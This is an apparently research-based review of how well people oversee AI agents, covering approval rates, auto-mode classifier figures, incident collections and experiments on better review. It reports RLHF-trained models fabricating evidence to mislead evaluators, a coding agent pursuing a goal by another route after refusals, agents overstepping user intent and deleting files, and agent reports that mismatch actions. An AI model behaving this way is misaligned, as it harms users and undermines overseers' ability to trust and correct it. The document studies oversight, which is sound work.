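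| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were barely more accurate than before, but evaluators accepted far more of their mistakes. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. Lower effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the difference. They used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

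A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that, during training, the model was given only the beginning of each story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings wasn't given the story at all. Training therefore had almost no way to reward correct arguments, though it could still reward persuasive ones.

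Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with complete stories, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in their repeat of the original setup, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also found that text was cut off in roughly a third of the problems in the programming experiment, but they didn't rerun it.

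The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that a rating model without the story imitates people who have no time to read it. The first point may explain the design, but it doesn't make the result typical of training in which the model has the information it needs.

The dispute is about what caused the misleading answers. It casts little doubt on the evaluators' judgements, which matter most for review. Evaluators had a few minutes, a bonus for being right, and either the story or the ability to run the program, yet they accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. These results don't show whether current training makes agents' reports similarly persuasive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised both satisfaction ratings and the frequency of misleading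 language, such as unverified claims, but that doesn't by itself show that readers accept more errors.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared how well reviewers catch seeded errors when they read a plan in full and when they read a summary of the same plan. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closest, but its participants always had access to the full trace and judged finished answers rather than plans. Without such a comparison, we don't know whether reviewers who read summaries would miss more bad plans, or how many more.

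The answer isn't obvious, because a summary has two opposing effects. It may leave out the dangerous step, in which case its reader has almost no chance of catching it. But if it mentions the step, the reader is more likely to notice it among three lines than among three hundred. If a reader never catches an omitted error, the catch rate with a summary is:

catch rate = share of errors the summary mentions × share of mentioned errors the reader catches

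In earlier experiments, Smyth and colleagues' agents mentioned 83% of the planted defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants caught 54% of wrong answers with a full trace. If both figures applied to the same plans, readers of a summary would need to catch more than 65% of the errors it mentioned to catch more errors overall than readers of the full record. The 65% is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two figures come from different kinds of work.

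A proper experiment would randomly assign each reviewer to see the full plan, the summary or both. It would include enough sound plans to measure false rejections, and it would record whether each summary mentioned the error, so that researchers could tell whether reviewers missed errors that the summary included or errors that it left out. It would also have to be much larger than the existing studies. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 54% to 40%, each group would have to make about 195 decisions on flawed plans, and more if each person made several of them. In the last Magentic-UI study, the participants who had the full trace made 24 such decisions.

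## Evidence from real use: logs, interviews and incident reports

Companies that sell agents have records of far more approvals than any experimenter could collect, from people whose own files were at stake. Researchers can use these records to measure how often people approve proposals, but usually can't tell how often people should have rejected them, because the records seldom show which proposals were bad.

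### Approval rates in Claude Code

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. In August, it put the rate at 97%, which means the share of rejected prompts had fallen by more than half. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. Users may have grown more tired of the prompts, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. The group answering prompts may also have changed, because auto mode, the subject of the earlier post, gave people who dislike prompts a way to avoid them.

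Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate still limits how many dangerous requests users can catch. People who reject only 3% of requests would miss at least seven in ten of the dangerous ones if 10% of requests were dangerous, but could catch them all if only 1% were.

Dangerous requests probably make up nearer 1% than 10% of prompts. When Anthropic ran its auto mode classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of them, and the company counted those blocks as false alarms. Some of these actions may be of kinds that never trigger a prompt, so dangerous requests could be more common among prompts. But if they make up much less than 3% of prompts, most of the rejections in the log were of requests that weren't dangerous.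 People also reject requests because they want the job done another way.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single actions. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan usually arrives before the work begins, while permission prompts interrupt it. Someone who asks for a plan has also already decided that the job deserves some thought.

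Many of these rejections may instead be requests for a different approach, since users also answer "No, keep planning" when they want to add a requirement or have changed their minds. The administrator might reject the eight-step clean-up because she wants the restart to wait until night, then approve the next version with step six still in it. She would lose the backup even though the log showed that she had rejected a plan.

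Each reading is probably true of some users. If closer reading explains most of the 39%, rejected plans should be flawed more often than approved ones, but Anthropic hasn't published that comparison. The *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment is a reason for caution, because participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted sound plans as often as flawed ones.

### Actions that nobody approves

An approval rate covers only the prompts that appear. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that turns off permission prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system).

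By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule by hand in their settings that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command, but far more allow any program written in a language such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad, since a Python program can delete a folder as easily as `rm` can, and Anthropic treats the two kinds as nearly equivalent.

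It is unclear which way this skews the 97% approval rate. Standing rules remove routine requests, so the remaining prompts should be more worth reading, which makes a 97% approval rate look worse. But the people who still see prompts may be more careful than average, or simply new to the program. The settings are easier to interpret than any approval rate because interpreting them doesn't require knowing which proposals were bad. In a quarter of sessions, nobody was reviewing individual actions at the start. Some of those users may have been working on a disposable copy of a system, where switching off the prompts would be sensible.

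Experience seems to push people in the same direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models and with Claude Code. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. In the longest sessions, the agent worked on its own for more than 40 minutes.

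Experienced users may interrupt more because they have become better at judging when to step in, or because they have turned off approval prompts and can object only by interrupting. Someone who approves every step can object at the next prompt instead, so more interruptions could go with less control overall. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which go wrong more often, and people who trusted agents from the start may be the ones who keep using them long enough to count as experienced. A count of interruptions doesn't show whether the user stopped a mistake or had just remembered another requirement.

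Anthropic also found that, as tasks became more complex, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Most of the actions Anthropic examined were low-risk and reversible. Reading every prompt for such actions would rarely be worth the time, so it may be reasonable for people to watch for problems instead of approving each step. But 40 minutes of watching is long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in.

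### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its logs to compare the outcomes of manual approval and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

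Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the share was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

This doesn't show that auto mode would have prevented the harm, because users chose their own mode. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves will use manual mode when a mistake can reach severity 7 and auto mode for tasks like tidying a test folder. Manual sessions would then look more dangerous even if human reviewers and the classifier were equally good at preventing harm.

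The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of which contain serious harm. If the system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions contain serious harm, though the two modes are equally safe. Nobody outside the company can rule out this explanation without knowing how many sessions the system did and did not flag in each mode.

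A person did not necessarily approve the harmful action in a manual session, because saved rules still let commands through in manual mode. Auto mode sets the broadest of those rules aside, so part of the gap may come from permissive settings rather than from people who read a prompt and missed the danger. The harm grades are also uncertain, because a model assigned them and Anthropic reports no human check of them. Anthropic published the comparison in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so it had the same interest here as in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

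Anthropic was more guarded when it first described auto mode, calling it "arguably" a step back for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The company had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out everything that nobody noticed and can't be used to estimate how common careful reviewers are.

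### Code review under a doubled load

An agent can quickly fill the limited hours that a company's reviewers have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, with data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

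The company's monthly pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
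| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but review did not grow as fast as the volume, which had tripled. If these shares and the volume cover roughly the same months, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

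Data on individual reviewers suggest that careful review is hard to scale up. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but afterwards approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no remarks. But it is unlikely that nearly all of the extra pull requests needed none.

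He and colleagues looked for signs that more defects got through and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

This result may mean that the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or that human review never caught many defects in the first place. There may also be defects that nobody has noticed yet, because somebody has to notice a problem before undoing a change, and people have fewer chances to do so when they read less. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Their measures don't cover outages, defects that nobody has traced or code that will be hard to maintain.

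AI-authored pull requests got at least as much human attention as others by the same author in the same month. Once the researchers allowed for size, people were about as likely to review them, wrote about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first review. Human review declined for all code as the volume grew, not because people decided to review AI's code less. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically.

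The study covers a single company, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to use them. It measures how much people reviewed, not how many bad changes they caught. Mistakes in code review are also easier to correct than mistakes at a permission prompt, because the change is not yet in use and developers can usually undo it later.

### What developers say about permission requests

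Logs record users' clicks but not the reasons for them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 |
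|---|---|
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

On this account, people roughly weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They pay close attention to requests that could do damage, and less when the agent works in an isolated environment or only needs to read files. When asked what they would permit, 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. More than half would never grant full administrator rights.

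The interviews also show why people stop following the rule. One participant worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read nothing in that time. Neither familiarity nor a deadline makes a particular command safer, though a deadline leaves less time for checking.

In Anthropic's test, 86% of paid testers approved a dangerous command, which casts some doubt on the claim that most developers check deletions carefully, although the testers had none of their own files at stake. The survey answers are also somewhat inconsistent. About 75 of the 107 respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully, so at least about two dozen claimed close attention without claiming careful reading.

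They may mean that they look for warning signs. About a third check which file a request names, and a quarter focus on the command or its title. These checks are quick and work well when the name shows the danger. They would be less reliable for `/srv/db-export-old`, and they fail for a command such as `npm run analyze`, which hid a leak in the online game.

A similar gap appears in how well people think they understand agents. In the survey, 73.0% claimed to understand fully what their agent does, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents' reports match their actions. In the interviews, where people answered in their own words, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. Many people had formed their understanding of the agent by looking at its changes afterwards, which helps them learn but comes too late to stop a deletion.

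An agent may also keep pursuing a goal after a reviewer rejects a request. One interviewee had refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. An agent often should look for another way after a refusal, but a bare "no" could mean either "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all". A log of approvals would show this case as a successful catch.

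Some developers want permission systems to learn from a user's past answers and predict future ones. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if people approve because they are tired or late, such a system would treat those approvals as preferences.

The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, so people with strong views about agents are probably overrepresented. The answers are all self-reports, which can be sincere but wrong, as the airline pilots' memories of the engine fire were. The most believable figure in the survey may be the 33.6% of respondents who admitted becoming less careful, since few people would invent that, and the true share could well be higher.

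### Public reports of file damage

People sometimes publish reports when an action they approved goes badly. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode", after "you only live once", is a common nickname for running an agent without permission prompts. The reports cover 13 agent programs, and most are entries on GitHub, where users and developers describe software problems.

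Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a working attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. Counting all 290 as accidents would nearly double the real number.

The researchers assigned causes to each report, often more than one. Problems with user review were a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the user got a prompt that did not show what the action would do to their files. Six reports involved both. Problems with the agent program's own safeguards (218 reports) and mistakes by the model (168) were more common causes.

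The 80 cases provide little evidence about how well people review, because nobody was reviewing. In one, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so it could clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. The user made the decision that mattered before there was any particular deletion to judge, and more careful reading wouldn't have helped because there were no prompts to read.

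The 31 cases are closer to the administrator's problem. In an example from the paper, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt shows a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the change and searches for the result. One of the answers approves the line and stops Codex from asking about that type of edit again. Another report concerns a short command, `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm run analyze`, doesn't show what it will do.

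Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything automatically. This is plausible and matches what the interviewed developers said about clicking every few seconds. But a collection of incidents can't establish it, because it has no comparison group of users who got fewer or clearer prompts.

The reports also can't show how risky automatic approval is. It played a part in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and 25% of Claude Code sessions start without prompts. These percentages are close, but comparing them doesn't measure the risk, because the reports cover many programs over two years and include weaknesses that hurt nobody. Sessions without prompts may also be longer or take place in safer environments. To estimate the risk, researchers would need the number of sessions with and without prompts, and the harm that occurred in each group.

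The collection is more useful for showing what happens after a mistake. Among the incidents and attacks where the recovery outcome was known, 40% involved data that could not be fully recovered, and another 29% took the user substantial effort to fix. In 68% of those where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These shares describe cases dramatic enough for someone to report, so they probably leave out files that vanished unnoticed or that their owners restored in a minute.

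Like other incident records, the collection leaves out correct rejections, so the 105 reports show ways approval can fail but not how often it does. The researchers labelled 100 reports themselves and had an agent label the whole collection, then reviewed its work, so the counts may contain some errors.

### A scientist supervising a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare record of who caught each error. A single scientist directed a team of Claude Code agents that ran X-ray measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Over three sessions and more than 50 hours of activity, the agents controlled the instrument, analysed the images and chose where to measure next. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to four specialist agents.

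The team kept complete transcripts, so the researchers could see who made each corrected error and who first caught it. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. These percentages exclude the lead agent's errors, which made up about half of the total.

| Session | Specialist agents' errors caught by the scientist | Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist | All agents' errors caught by the scientist |
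|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 24 | 12 of 53 | 15 of 77 (19%) |
| Second | 8 of 64 | 4 of 73 | 12 of 137 (9%) |
| Third | 15 of 57 | 11 of 64 | 26 of 121 (21%) |

The agents caught the rest, either in their own work or in each other's. The last column shows the scientist's share of the errors that were caught, which is not the same as the scientist's catch rate. The table leaves out errors that nobody caught, so the scientist's share of all errors must be the same or lower. But the column also doesn't count any errors the scientist would have caught if an agent hadn't corrected them first.

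The scientist also could not have read everything. The team's messages in each session totalled between 1.9 and 2.6 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and the scientist wrote less than 1% of that. Some of the agents' questions were hardly worth the interruption. For example, the agent that controlled the instrument asked for permission to change a sample's name slightly.

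The scientist often caught errors by looking at results. For example, the agents' live plots showed that the measuring points lay on a grid with gaps of 0.05 millimetres, although the scientist had asked for a minimum step of 0.01. The setting was correct, as the lead agent had confirmed, but the program wasn't applying it. Someone who reviewed only the plan, or the agent's report of its settings, would have found nothing wrong. In another case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of crystal structure, and the agents then traced the cause.

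Agents more often found errors by reading code and logs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of checking complement each other, which would support joint review. Anthropic's testers rarely caught a command that the classifier had missed, which suggests the opposite. One likely reason is that the scientist had a picture of the result and an idea of what it should look like, neither of which the agents were using. The testers had only the text of the command, which the classifier could read as well as they could.

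Agents also checked the scientist, who introduced 21 errors over the three sessions, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The agents caught 19 of them. Reviewers of a plan may also be wrong about the facts, and an agent that can question an instruction gives them some protection.

A language model from Anthropic, the company whose agents ran the experiment, identified and labelled the errors. Two OpenAI models checked the corrections and confirmed 79% and 84% of them in full, including who did what. A human checker confirmed 18 of 21. The study covered one scientist and three sessions, so the changes from 9% to 21% can't be attributed to practice or any other single cause. In the second session, for instance, the lead agent could hold less text in its working memory and the program had to condense that text 21 times, after which the specialist agents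 corrected many of the lead agent's statements.

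## Tests of ways to improve review

The scientist at Brookhaven could compare the agents' measurements with what a sound result should look like. Most people who approve a plan have no such reference, and telling them to pay more attention doesn't give them one. Researchers and companies have instead tried to cut the number of decisions reviewers make, or to change what happens just before each one. Few measured whether reviewers then rejected more bad plans without also rejecting more good ones.

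### Asking less often

People can give each review request more attention when there are fewer of them, provided that the right ones remain. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of when to ask for a check as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each. When a result looked wrong, most people went back to the start of the record, read forward until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. Checking only at the end makes the search and the wait long, while checking after every step wastes time on steps that were fine.

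For a stretch of steps between two checks, the model's expected time is roughly:

time = check + chance of an error in the stretch × (search + correction + redoing)

Longer stretches between checks mean fewer checks, but each stretch is more likely to contain an error. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a two-step stretch contains an error 19% of the time and a five-step stretch 41%. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checks with the lowest expected total. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the other three 85% to 90%. Someone who has verified step one checks again after steps two, three and five, so one check covers the last two steps, which are more reliable.

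In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task both with a single check at the end and with the model's checks. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

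These results are about speed. In the model, a person who checks always sees whether the work is correct, but other experiments give reason to doubt this. Even in the first small study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. The simulated agent was also poor. At its success rates per step, it would finish only about a third of tasks without a mistake. A better agent would need fewer checks, so the time saved would probably shrink.

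A bigger problem for the disk clean-up is that the model's checks come after the steps they cover. The administrator would learn from a check after step six that her backup was gone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors can't be undone, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. Such a check would protect the backup only if it came before the deletion.

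Wang and colleagues recommend basing approval requests on risk, so that reading a project file needs no approval but changing a system file does. They cite a research system called RTBAS, which stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and lost 2% of its usefulness. They also write that no commercial product screens by risk, but Claude Code's auto mode appears to do so. It allows file reads and edits inside the project and sends riskier actions to a classifier. Perhaps they don't count auto mode because it usually blocks a risky action instead of asking a person.

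Asking for approval only when a request seems risky could also make dangerous requests a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a filter automatically approves 900 harmless ones. The reviewer then sees 100 requests, of which 10% are dangerous instead of 1%. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare. But nobody reviews the dangerous requests that the filter wrongly approves. If it approves 4 of the 10, even a perfect reviewer can catch only 6.

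That loss matters less if people were catching few of them anyway. Reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would catch between one and two of the original 10. To match that after the filter, they would need to catch about 23% of the remaining 6. They might well manage that with only a tenth as many prompts to review, but no experiment has tested it.

An agent can also ask questions before it starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which being able to ask for clarification improved agents' success on vaguely worded programming tasks by up to 74%. The administrator could have answered "May I delete anything besides logs and caches?" in a few seconds. But an agent can ask only about things it is unsure of, so it won't ask about the folder if it is sure the folder is old.

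### Showing effects and assumptions

Reviewers need to know what a command will change, but the raw command shows only what will run. For step six, a better prompt would show which files are in the folder, that the deletion is permanent, and that the agent has found no other backup. The maze experiments support this approach, since people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a drawn path made the mistake easy to see. But in a test with 12 participants, a checklist of requirements and assumptions for Magentic-UI didn't help people catch more wrong answers than the full trace did.

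One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account of its work. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and what it had done. One agent's list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A tidier version of that list would still have shown the wrong date.

Ordinary software can establish some facts about a command's effects without asking the agent, such as how many files it would delete and whether another copy exists. Anthropic now provides its classifier with facts of this kind, including which unsaved changes to a project could be lost before a command that might discard them, and whether the destination is public or private before an upload. The same facts might help human reviewers, but that would need a separate test.

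Showing a plan's effects gives the reviewer more to read. A list of 3,000 files is no easier to judge than the command that deletes them, so somebody has to decide which effects matter. In Wright's convoy experiments, a true and relevant detail made people accept more wrong recommendations when they had no way to resolve the doubt it raised. This favours a short display of facts that the reviewer can act on, such as the names of the three largest files, with a button that opens the folder. The display would still leave out facts that no program can detect, like the March email about the broken backup.

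### Making people judge first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes a person think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pause to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people from a website for paid online tasks. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, and it identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time.

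Two groups immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other groups used forcing designs. One had to decide before seeing the suggestion, one had to click a button to see it, and one had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how people picked the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
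|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all questions, people scored 57% with the forcing designs and 56% with explanations. These averages imply that forcing lowered scores by a few points where the AI was right, which is equivalent to rejecting some good plans. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than having to wait for it.

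Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who trusted and liked their system less tended to do better when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others in getting both choices right, but the two groups gained about equally in picking the ingredient to remove.

Reviewers may switch off a feature they find annoying. The usual reply is to save it for high-stakes decisions, where a half-minute delay matters far less than a lost database. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier studies of overreliance used multiple-choice questions with one right answer. Their results may not apply to plans, which can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed as options.

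*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on people reviewing plans written by GPT-4o. In each of five writing tasks, 214 participants saw a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, then either answered a forcing question or clicked "Proceed". Afterward, they rated the work again and wrote comments.

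One group had to choose a step and say what the AI had assumed in planning it, using a short list or their own words. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group did neither. The first group accepted the flawed work least often, and the second accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

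The statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks is harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as showing that the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question, which contradicts their main result. The model also reverses two patterns in the raw figures: the exact order of the four groups by accuracy, and the finding that sound plans were easier to judge than flawed ones. These results would make sense if the model was mislabeled and actually predicts inaccurate feedback, in which case the assumptions question would have a clear advantage over no question. That explanation is a guess, and without a correction we can't tell from the experiment whether the question helps.

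Interviews with 12 other people, who tried the prompts while thinking aloud, suggest how the prompts might help. Five of them had focused mainly on the draft and paid less attention to the plan. The questions led people to return to the plan, and often to the source material as well. In the main experiment, reported overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups. For the administrator, "What does this step assume?" is a promising question, because the dangerous assumption in step six is that nobody needs the folder. However, GPT-4o wrote the suggested answers, and a model that had overlooked the backup might also omit that assumption.

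### Practice with failures and planted tests

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the idea that people check a machine more carefully after watching it fail. The 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid failed to report, while others were only told that it might fail.

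Those who had experienced the missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as before and followed wrong ones as often as the other group. In related 2008 work by the same research team, people who experienced wrong diagnoses in training then checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but some still followed wrong advice. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

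Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that failures had strong effects. This fits the attention theory of complacency and suggests that a training course helps for a while, but months of reliable service may undo the benefit.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. The Berlin experiments suggest that such measures can still reduce it. The closest evidence for AI agents comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, though the study had no comparison group that continued without seeing theirs.

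Planted tests repeat the lesson during ordinary work. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then learn whether they spotted the fake threat, feedback they seldom get otherwise because real threats are so rare. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the technique to make threats seem more common and to measure screeners' performance.

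Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the principle in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for a letter among similar ones. In the first experiment, 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained the target. Students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained the target and showed them where it was after each answer. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the extra displays raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

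False alarms did not increase, so people weren't just saying "yes" more often, although false alarms were already so rare that a small increase would be hard to detect. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often in the planted displays, but didn't inspect more letters. Another experiment suggested that the planted displays work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the improvement.

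The benefit didn't spread to other targets. When every planted display contained a T, people got no better at finding the other target, an O. If an employer plants only obviously destructive commands, reviewers might therefore get better at spotting those but remain just as likely to miss a deletion with a harmless name. The Berlin group's trainees had the same problem with wrong diagnoses. A useful programme would need planted plans with missing steps, misleading labels and dangerous combinations, and someone would have to keep inventing new ones.

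It would also take a lot of reviewing. The 50 planted displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, an employer would have to plant 320 more dangerous ones to reach 25%. Planting fewer might still help and would at least give an estimate of each reviewer's catch rate, which few organisations have. Approved test commands must also never run, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text its testers saw.

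Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect in visual search, including a forced delay before people could answer and a display of the areas they hadn't yet searched. Studies in which two people searched the same image have had conflicting results. None of this research involved plans, but it is a reason to test a waiting period or a second signature before relying on either.

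### Holding reviewers accountable

Reviewers may check more if they expect to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task and told some that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission errors (missing events the automation didn't flag) and commission errors (following its wrong advice) than students who were not accountable.

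The same approach did not reliably help the professional pilots in the 1998 simulator study with the false engine fire. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professionals may also already feel accountable, so telling them they are would add little.

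Accountability is easy to announce, but blaming reviewers only for bad approvals encourages them to reject sound plans. An employer can reduce this by checking a sample of rejections as well as approvals, and by judging each decision on what the reviewer could have known at the time. The administrator could have opened the folder, so it would be fair to ask why she didn't. It would be less fair to ask this of a colleague who had 40 prompts to review and a one-line description of each. Accountability gives people more reason to check, but does little for someone who has no means to do so.

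### Letting a classifier screen first

In March 2026, Anthropic described how auto mode's classifier works. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. The company measured what each stage contributes using 10,000 employee actions and 52 real cases of overreach.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
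| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

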